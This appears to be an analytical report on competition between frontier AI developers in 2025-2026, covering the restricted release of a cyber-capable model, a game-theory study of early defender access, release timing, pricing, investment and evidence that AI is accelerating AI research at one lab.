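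On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which it acknowledged was weaker than Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, Anthropic wanted to test the new model's safeguards against cyberattacks in public use before releasing Mythos-class models widely. Anthropic had probably scheduled the release before it announced Mythos nine days earlier, but it used Opus 4.7 to test safeguards because it had decided to hold Mythos back.

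Opus 4.7 outscored GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on several important benchmarks, so Anthropic still had a competitive product to sell. But Anthropic gave up first place among public models. Mythos Preview would probably have beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which stayed at the top of the ECI until GPT-5.5 Pro replaced it.

Anthropic may have kept the release small out of caution, but it may also have lacked the computing power to offer such an expensive model to everyone. Mythos Preview cost customers four to five times as much per token as GPT-5.5. In April some users complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse and suspected that Anthropic had diverted computing power to Mythos, which the company denied. The small release would be stronger evidence of restraint if Mythos Preview had been cheap to run.

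### Reactions and existing plans

GPT-5.5 appeared 16 days after the Mythos announcement. That was too soon for OpenAI to have trained it in response, though OpenAI may have brought the launch forward.

AISI initially reported that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts and the early version of Mythos Preview in three. Axios took this as a sign that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing. AISI later reported three completions for GPT-5.5 and six for the newer Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, two equally good models could differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. "Cooling Tower", which GPT-5.5 did not complete, and the newer exploit benchmarks are stronger evidence that a gap remains.

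Outside cybersecurity, how Mythos Preview compared with GPT-5.5 depended on the task. R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, 19 points behind Mythos Preview. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, with 82.7%. GPT-5.5 Pro's ECI score of about 161 was close to pointestimate's estimate for Mythos Preview. If that estimate is right, Anthropic's lead over public models in general capability lasted about two weeks after the announcement, but it still led in exploit development in June.

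OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and offered less restricted versions to vetted defenders through a programme called Trusted Access. It could instead have competed for customers by advertising unrestricted access to the cyber skills Anthropic was withholding in Mythos. OpenAI may have planned its restrictions before April, so they do not prove that Anthropic's caution spread, but they are evidence against the simple prediction that a large lead makes the follower drop its precautions.

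In late April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House, citing national security, had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. By 5 May, the administration was also considering safety reviews for new AI models.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected users and Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly higher than Mythos Preview, so the public had access to comparable coding ability 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced in April. Anthropic blocked Fable 5's answers in high-risk areas of cybersecurity and biology.

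Anthropic had said since April that it aimed to release a Mythos model publicly. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), product head Dianne Na Penn attributed the timing to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Competition may also have mattered, since GPT-5.5 had been on sale for nearly seven weeks. A company would have reason to give this explanation even if a rival had hurried the release, but Anthropic did add safeguards that Mythos Preview's selected users did not face.

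Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Fable 5's 84 days at the top of the ECI therefore include 19 days when customers presumably could not use it. OpenAI also limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. A Lawfare analysis published in October argued that the government had in practice created a licensing system, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

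Anthropic's withdrawal and OpenAI's limited release were responses to government pressure. The government restricted both companies, which suggests it cared more about what the models could do than about which company was ahead. A company also gains less by finishing a model a month before its rival if the government can delay the release by a month.

### Who gets the model first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) analyses when a restricted release would help defenders. Its model has three players: an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab can release a new AI model to everyone at once, give it to the defender alone for a chosen number of weeks, or withhold it from both. A player without the new model uses the previous generation.

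The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch over about nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can also find the flaw by comparing the patched software with the old version. Each week, a player attempts one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model.

A step with a 31% chance of success each week takes an average of 1/0.31, or about 3.2, weeks. The table adds up these times using the paper's estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It assumes a single flaw and leaves out attacks based on studying a patch.

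| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up the defender by three weeks but speeds up the attacker by more, so the attacker's head start grows from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. If only the defender has the model, the patch is ready 1.5 weeks before the exploit. The defender therefore benefits more from exclusive access than from better AI in general.

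The full game gives a similar result. When both sides advance from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's total losses barely change. Holding the attacker back at Opus 4.6 cuts attack frequency to 0.26 and the defender's losses by more than a quarter. The best period of exclusive access is 24 weeks when there are two flaws to fix and 12 weeks when there is one. A larger improvement between model generations makes a longer period worthwhile.

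These periods depend on how much the lab loses by delaying release, which Landolt and colleagues could not measure. They tried a range of values and chose one at which the lab faced a real trade-off. With a higher value, the lab would release sooner.

The success rates are uncertain too. Landolt and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a collection of benchmark results and developers' system cards and had it estimate the rates in the role of five different security experts. Five personas of one AI model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Giving the defender early access was best in 95% of simulations of the Mythos release, but those simulations varied the rates only as much as the personas disagreed.

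The conclusion that the attacker's head start grows is particularly sensitive to these estimates. It depends on GPT-5.1's estimate that Mythos Preview improved exploit development much more than patching. If the new model had doubled every success rate, the head start would have shrunk slightly, from 1.5 weeks to 1.2. The advantage of giving defenders early access doesn't depend on this imbalance, because a faster defender facing an unchanged attacker is always better off.

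Landolt and colleagues leave a second lab for future work, which is their analysis's most important omission for understanding competition between developers. OpenAI released a model with some comparable skills little more than two weeks into the recommended 24-week period. Attackers stay a generation behind only if every company with a similar model restricts it. A lab can therefore give defenders a head start by itself if its lead is large, but otherwise it needs its rivals' cooperation.

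### The rise in disclosed flaws

Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws disclosed by 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Bogaart and colleagues reported that it reached about 1,500 in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview's help, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

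These figures are what one would expect if defenders were using their early access, but Mythos Preview's skill may explain only part of the increase. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, and OpenAI funded its own programme. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for such a thorough search. A comparison with organisations that spent similar amounts on older models would help separate the effect of the model's skill from the effect of the spending.

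Fixing a flaw also does not necessarily prevent an attack. Attackers might never have targeted some of these flaws, and a published patch can help them find the ones that users have not yet fixed. Defenders found and reported far more flaws than before, but to test the theory in *The Oracle's Gambit*, researchers would need to know whether successful attacks became rarer.

### Compared with GPT-4

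| | GPT-4 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Margin above trend | About six months | One or two months overall, about seven in exploit development |
| Time ahead of rivals' public models | 352 days | About 16 days overall, at least 65 in exploit development |
| Initial access | Any paying ChatGPT customer | Selected organisations |
| Rivals' readiness | Most lacked the computing power to match it | OpenAI had a similar model almost ready |

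GPT-4 was about three points above the ECI trend when the frontier was gaining six points a year, which gives the six-month figure. Mythos Preview has no official ECI score, so its overall figures rest on pointestimate's calculation. The 65 days run from the announcement to Epoch AI's analysis on 11 June, when GPT-5.5 was still behind.

In exploit development, Mythos Preview's lead looks similar to GPT-4's, but GPT-4's rivals needed new chips, money and, in Google's case, a reorganisation before they could catch up. OpenAI had already made those investments by April 2026, so its quick response is weak evidence that Mythos Preview made it work harder.

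OpenAI and Anthropic used their leads differently. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's safety before most rivals knew the model existed, then released it widely. Anthropic announced its lead while restricting access to Claude Mythos. That let defenders start work, but it also gave competitors scores to aim for, nine weeks before Anthropic offered the public a comparable product.

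## Release timing, prices and investment

GPT-4 and Mythos Preview are only two cases, and other events could explain much of what their rivals did. Release dates, prices and budgets provide many more observations, although most come from 2025 and 2026, when competition was close. These data show that customers respond strongly to the size of a lead, but they offer little evidence that rivals respond faster when the lead is larger.

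### A year of launches

The table shows the main launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the year from 18 November 2025. It leaves out cheaper models and any Opus models Anthropic launched after Fable. Dates up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI, and later dates come from company announcements and news reports.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (24th) | | Gemini 3 Pro (18th) |
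| December | | GPT-5.2 (11th) | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5th) | GPT-5.3 Codex (5th) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19th) |
| March | | GPT-5.4 (5th) | |
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 (16th) | GPT-5.5 (23rd) | |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 (28th) | | |
| June | Claude Fable 5 (9th) | | |
| July | | GPT-5.6 (9th) | |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (1st) | GPT-6 Astra (3rd) | |
| October | | | Gemini 4 Argon (13th) |
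| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (9th) | GPT-6.2 Astra (17th) | Gemini 4 Carbon (10th) |

The two launches on 5 February could have fallen on the same day by chance, because the companies favour the same days of the week. Ten of these 18 launches came on a Thursday and six on a Tuesday. If each launch had kept its weekday but fallen in a random week, the chance of at least one same-day clash during the year would have been about 50%.

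Six pairs of launches by different companies came within seven days of each other. If launches were timed at random, an average year would have between four and five such pairs, and about a third of years would have six or more. The six pairs are therefore consistent with chance, though one year of dates is too little to rule out moderate clustering.

A larger dataset gives some evidence that releases cluster. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every company and can switch between them by changing one setting, in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Models in the top quarter for capability arrived at an average rate of 0.54 a week. If they had arrived independently at that rate, about 42% of weeks would have had at least one, but only 24% did. Part of the difference is probably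 because companies launch several versions of a model together, and each version counts separately.

Anthropic released eight of the 30 frontier models in the main part of this dataset, a median of one week after a rival's release. If the dates had been random, the median gap would have been about three and a half weeks. Anthropic may have timed its launches to answer its rivals, but eight launches are too few to be sure.

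Zhang and colleagues also built a game in which two equally capable developers decide each month whether to pay for a new release. The players never release in the same month, because a new model earns less when the rival's is also new. Real companies often release in the same month, as they did in five of the months in the table. This may be because customers take weeks to switch, so a company that releases a model within days of a rival's can reach them before they have moved.

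Rivals did not launch models sooner after larger leads. In Epoch AI's July scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.0 points ahead of the best rival model at its launch, and the next rival launch came 35 days later. Gemini 3 Pro led by almost 3 points, and the next rival launch came 6 days later. Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and the next rival launch came 30 days later.

Even Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released six days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, was probably not a response to it. Anthropic's identifier for Opus 4.5 contains the date 1 November 2025, which suggests that Anthropic had finished the model more than two weeks before Gemini 3 Pro came out. S&P Global (2026), however, described Opus 4.5 as the first in a run of announcements set off by Gemini 3.

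Companies do not always choose their own release dates. The US government influenced the timing of both GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's relaunch of Fable 5. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July 2026. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) noted that this was just days after the Fable 5 relaunch.

### OpenAI's alarm in December 2025

The best-documented reaction to a rival's lead began on 1 December 2025, 13 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, when Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman also paused work on Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

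OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. Sun (2025) cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI had moved the launch up to December 9th from later in the month. If so, the code red brought the release forward by at most three weeks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the launch was a direct result of the code red. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) reports that she said the extra effort had helped, but that some customers had already been testing the model for several weeks.

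On both accounts, OpenAI had the model before Altman raised the alarm. The alarm could have changed the launch date and the final improvements, but not the research behind the model. The release was also incremental. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 62 on one index of coding ability, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

Altman first moved effort between projects, which a company can do in a day, rather than increasing total effort. Delaying advertising postponed a new source of income, so he evidently thought that losing ChatGPT users would cost more. Keegan suggests that he feared lacking the cash for computing deals worth $1.4 trillion. A follower with smaller commitments might have reacted less strongly to the same gap.

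The phrase "code red" may make the episode sound more exceptional than it was. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Bloomberg that the company used such declarations to focus staff on one goal (*OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Altman had reacted to losses he expected, most of which did not happen. He later said Gemini 3 had done less damage than he feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

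### Time for safety testing

OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, but less time on later models. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had compressed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had days for work that had once taken months, and that some had less than a week to test o3. METR had about three weeks to test that model.

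People familiar with the o3 tests blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

These reports fit the idea that a large lead gives a developer more time to be careful. OpenAI had no close public rival when it tested GPT-4, whereas Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of OpenAI's models in the weeks before o3 came out. But OpenAI was also releasing models much more often by 2025, and a modest upgrade may need less testing than a larger advance like GPT-4. Total testing hours would be a better measure than the number of days, but OpenAI has not published them.

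Google's launch of Gemini 4 Argon shows that a follower does not always rush. Google had gone a long time without a new top-end model, so it had a strong commercial reason to hurry. It nevertheless gave the model first to a small group of cybersecurity partners, on 30 September 2026 (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026), and released it generally 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Anthropic, which had a larger lead in cybersecurity, had earlier taken 63 days from announcing Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5.

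### Does early release pay?

Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, tested whether developers who share models on Hugging Face benefit from releasing them quickly. Their sample contains 66,935 models adapted from 805 base models released in 2024. For each adapted model, they recorded its number of likes from users, how long after the base model it appeared, and how many other adaptations of the same base model came out that week.

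Among models with similar download totals, those released 100 days later had about 10% fewer likes, and those with twice as many competitors in the same week had about 5% fewer. The link between later release and fewer likes held in 11 of the 12 monthly groups of base models.

However, Liu and colleagues counted every model's likes on the same day in February 2026. Later models had less time to collect likes, so they would have had fewer even if users did not care which model came first. Comparing models with similar download totals only partly corrects for this.

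The study also provides only indirect evidence about frontier developers. Adapting an existing model costs far less than training a new one, and developers in the sample weren't deciding whether to cut months of safety tests. Liu and colleagues based their theory on Hill and Stein's research on structural biology, which found that scientists in crowded races finished sooner and did worse work. The Hugging Face data don't measure technical quality or safety, so they can suggest a reason to hurry but can't show how hurrying affects the models.

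### What customers will pay for a lead

OpenRouter's sales records give a more direct measure of the reward for being ahead. Zhang and colleagues estimated how a model's share of usage depends on its capability and price. For two models that are otherwise alike, their equation implies:

usage ratio = e^(2.74 × capability gap) × (price ratio)^(−λ)

The capability gap is measured in standard deviations across models. The frontier advances by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so a three-month lead is a gap of about 0.26, which doubles usage at equal prices. The number λ measures how strongly customers avoid higher prices. Zhang and colleagues had no experiment that varied prices at random, so their estimates of λ vary widely. The table's last column uses values of λ from 0.69, estimated by comparing models with different prices, to 1.87, estimated from developers' profit margins.

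| Lead over the rival model | Usage at equal prices | Price at which usage would be equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times the rival's | 1.1 to 1.4 times the rival's |
| 3 months | 2.0 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 4.1 times | 2.1 to 7.7 times |

The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much usage a company loses by delaying a release for extra safety testing. Suppose the company holds back a finished model for a month while its rivals keep improving. If it would otherwise have had 20% of the market, its usage falls by about 18%. If it would have had 80%, its usage falls by only about 5%, because most of its customers still prefer its model to the alternatives. A company far enough ahead to dominate the market therefore loses a smaller fraction of its usage from a delay than one of several close rivals would.

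These estimates apply best to customers who can easily switch models. OpenRouter's users are mostly software developers who want that option, and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Claude through an app. Unmeasured differences between models, such as reliability, could also explain part of the apparent effect of capability.

Customers pay a large premium for the best models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the cost of running the same set of tests on several models in July 2026: $5,631 for Claude Fable 5, $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2,437 for Kimi K3 and $712 for GLM-5.2. Claude Fable 5 cost almost eight times as much as GLM-5.2, which had scored about five points below the best closed model on those tests.

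Some cheaper models are less capable than they appear. Z.ai released GLM-5 six days after Claude Opus 4.6, and many people on social media called it a cheaper alternative, according to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. Epoch AI scored GLM-5 nine points below Opus 4.6, a gap equal to about eight months of progress at the rate frontier models improve.

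### What happens when rivals catch up

Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model when a rival matches it. On OpenRouter, the list price of a paid model changed in only 3.5% of the weeks it was on sale, and prices for heavily used models rose as often as they fell. Yet the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year, because new models offered it for less. DeepSeek-R1, an extreme example, cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview.

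Low cost is an obvious selling point when no company has a clear lead in capability. In November 2026, eight days after Claude Fable 5.2 took first place, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on one test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. The day after OpenAI's launch, Google launched a cheaper model with a similar pitch, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

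When rivals pass a model, it mainly loses customers. The median frontier model lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took roughly four fifths of the lost share. Customers moved gradually, and the first half of their adjustment to a new release took about five and a half weeks.

How quickly a frontier model loses usage share depends on the type of work. A frontier model's share of programming use halved in nine weeks, while its share of role-play use took seven months to halve. Its share of translation use did not measurably decline in the first year. Programming makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, so a lead there brings in the most usage, but the benefits also fade fastest.

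A company can hold its market position for longer than any one of its models does. Anthropic had the largest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks up to May 2026, even though OpenAI had the top ECI score for most of that time. Capability leads over the other main developers closed by about 40 to 50% a year, far more slowly than individual models lost customers.

Cheaper models have still taken much of the growth. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July, even though their usage almost tripled. Token counts give cheap models more weight than revenue does.

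### How investors reacted

Taboga compared share prices after two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, narrowed the gap with the frontier.

| | After DeepSeek-R1 (24–27 January 2025) | After Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
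| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Z.ai | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

In January 2025, share prices fell most among companies that sold equipment to AI developers. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. They were reacting to how DeepSeek had caught up as much as to the smaller lead. They also reacted late, as DeepSeek's R1 model had been available since 20 January.

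Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, and the companies it hurt most were its closest competitors. One of them, Z.ai, had made the best open-weight model until then and had no large business outside AI. Contracts linked to the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5.0% and 1.8%. When a follower catches up, other followers may lose more than the leader.

Taboga cautions that these figures do not isolate the effect of either model. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran.

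The loss of confidence in January 2025 did not reduce investment. Within two weeks, the four largest American cloud companies had published plans to spend about $325 billion that year, mostly on data centres and chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. A smaller lead over Chinese developers may have encouraged some of this spending, but the companies were already expanding quickly before DeepSeek's release.

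### Followers that spent more and followers that left

Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that falling behind strongly discourages investment. In their model, a company's market share drops from 27% to 14% if it falls about three and a half months behind two equal rivals, and rises to 46% if it moves the same distance ahead. In a version where companies choose how much to invest, the one that is behind spends almost nothing.

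After Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each. Its capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, although some of that was for advertising and other products.

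In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.57 on the ECI, 3.3 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. That gap is about three months of progress, close to the gap at which the model predicts almost no investment. Meta kept investing and released Muse Wonder in October. It could pay for the work from its advertising profits, and it wanted AI for its own apps as well as to sell.

Apple could also have afforded to build a frontier model, but it chose to use Google's. In January 2026, the two companies announced that Gemini would be the basis for Apple's next generation of models. Bloomberg had reported a likely price of about $1 billion a year, a small fraction of Meta's spending. Apple makes most of its money from devices, so it needed a good model but not necessarily its own. It could also negotiate with several suppliers, which would have been harder if one developer had been far ahead.

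Start-ups had fewer choices. Inflection and Adept lost their founders to Microsoft and Amazon in 2024, and that August Google rehired the founders of Character.AI in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. These companies had raised large sums, but not enough to keep building larger models without substantial revenue.

Chinese start-ups provide a closer comparison, because several similar companies faced DeepSeek's success at the same time. By March 2025, 01.AI had stopped training large models from scratch and was selling business software built on DeepSeek's models. Baichuan concentrated on medicine. Moonshot cut its marketing and put more effort into training, and by July 2026 its Kimi K3 was close to the frontier. But Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

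The same advance by a rival therefore led some followers to quit and others to try harder. Access to money and the value of having their own model explain the difference better than distance from the leader does. Inflection gave up when its model was close to GPT-4, and Meta increased its spending after falling further behind. These cases fit economic models in which a follower leaves because its expected income no longer covers its costs, but not a rule that followers quit once the gap reaches a certain size.

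The timing also counts against that rule. Mistral AI, xAI and DeepSeek all started while GPT-4 was far ahead, and most of the departures came after rivals had caught up.

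## Whether a lead grows when models help build their successors

AI models now write much of the code that companies use to develop the next ones. If a better model makes a company's researchers faster, the company finishes its next model sooner, which makes the researchers faster again. A lead could then widen, whereas most public leads since 2023 have closed within months. AI seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, but there is no good evidence yet that it speeds up a leader more than the companies just behind it.

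### The feedback argument

Suppose a leader is six months ahead and its research runs 1.5 times as fast as its rival's. Over a year, the leader makes as much progress as the rival would make in 18 months, so its lead grows from six months to 12. After a second year, the lead would be 18 months.

This assumes the leader stays 1.5 times as fast, but the follower may get the same boost once its own model is good enough. Suppose a model at a certain level doubles any developer's research speed, and the leader reaches that level six months before the follower. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 12 months at the old speed. From then on, both work at double speed. The gap in capability has doubled, but the follower still reaches each new level six months after the leader did.

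The catch-up lag itself can grow only if the leader gains something from its head start that the follower does not gain later. One possibility is revenue, which the leader can spend on more chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Being first with a model that customers want could therefore give a company a lasting advantage in computing power.

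### What cancels the gain

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part gets. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that a fixed number of chips can't run any faster, making the other half four times as fast speeds up the project by only 1.6 times. Even if the other half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. People can also limit the speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code.

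Followers also learn from leaders through papers, new staff and distillation. The table assumes that this learning closes a fixed share of the gap each month, as in Gan's model of a leader that stops. The leader starts six months ahead, and its own research is 1.5 times as fast as the follower's.

| Share of the gap closed each month | Lead after one year | Where the lead settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 months | It keeps growing |
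| 2% | 10.1 months | 25 months |
| 5% | 7.8 months | 10 months |
| 13% | 4.3 months | 3.8 months |

Gan's scenario, which rests on assumptions rather than measurements, implies the 13% rate. At that rate the lead shrinks even though the leader's research is 50% faster. The table mainly shows how much the outcome depends on this rate, which nobody knows.

### Anthropic's evidence about its own research

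By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on lines of code without regard to their quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined what the eightfold increase in code implies about research speed. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, the other work limits how much code a researcher can use. For example, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and now took none, they could do twice as much of everything, and so would produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase means that AI has also sped up the other work, or that staff now produce a lot of code they would not have written before.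 Anthropic gives examples of such code. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without AI, Anthropic would probably never have had someone spend four years on them.

Commenters on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised the same problem with estimates of the share of work that AI does. Having AI changes which work a company chooses to do. One commenter preferred to ask how much faster staff would have to work without AI to make the same progress, although staff without AI would still do a different mix of work.

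Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary of that survey counted one missing answer as a no.

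The fourfold productivity figure compares working with Mythos Preview to working without AI, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't measure Anthropic's advantage over its rivals. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.4, and if it made them three times as productive, Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.4 was a factor of 4/3, or about 1.33, before any losses to bottlenecks.

Tests with fixed goals show the largest gains. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast.

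Claude's research judgement is harder to assess. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the models were not yet good replacements for the researcher.

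### METR's assessment

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

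On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

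When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times. One possible reason is that the internal index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later acceleration look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less for benchmarks than other developers do.

Neither figure can be used to calculate how a lead grows. The 1.9 compares Anthropic with its own past, but the calculation requires Anthropic's speed relative to OpenAI's or Google's in the same months. If all three companies had doubled their speed, Anthropic would have gained nothing on the others. METR has not published a similar assessment of another company.

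Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could copy at least some of what is making it faster. If that information got out, the lead would shrink, so a leader that benefits from AI research has a reason to be secretive.

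Anthropic's public estimate was a little lower than METR's. In August 2026 it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference is small, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace due to AI as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

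### What public models can do

METR also tests public models on tasks that resemble AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. In METR's original data, time horizons had doubled every four months. At that rate, a company six months ahead of a rival has models that can handle tasks about three times as long.

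The models were weaker on tasks that need judgement than on coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar limit when it studied earlier acceleration. That acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train models by reinforcement learning.

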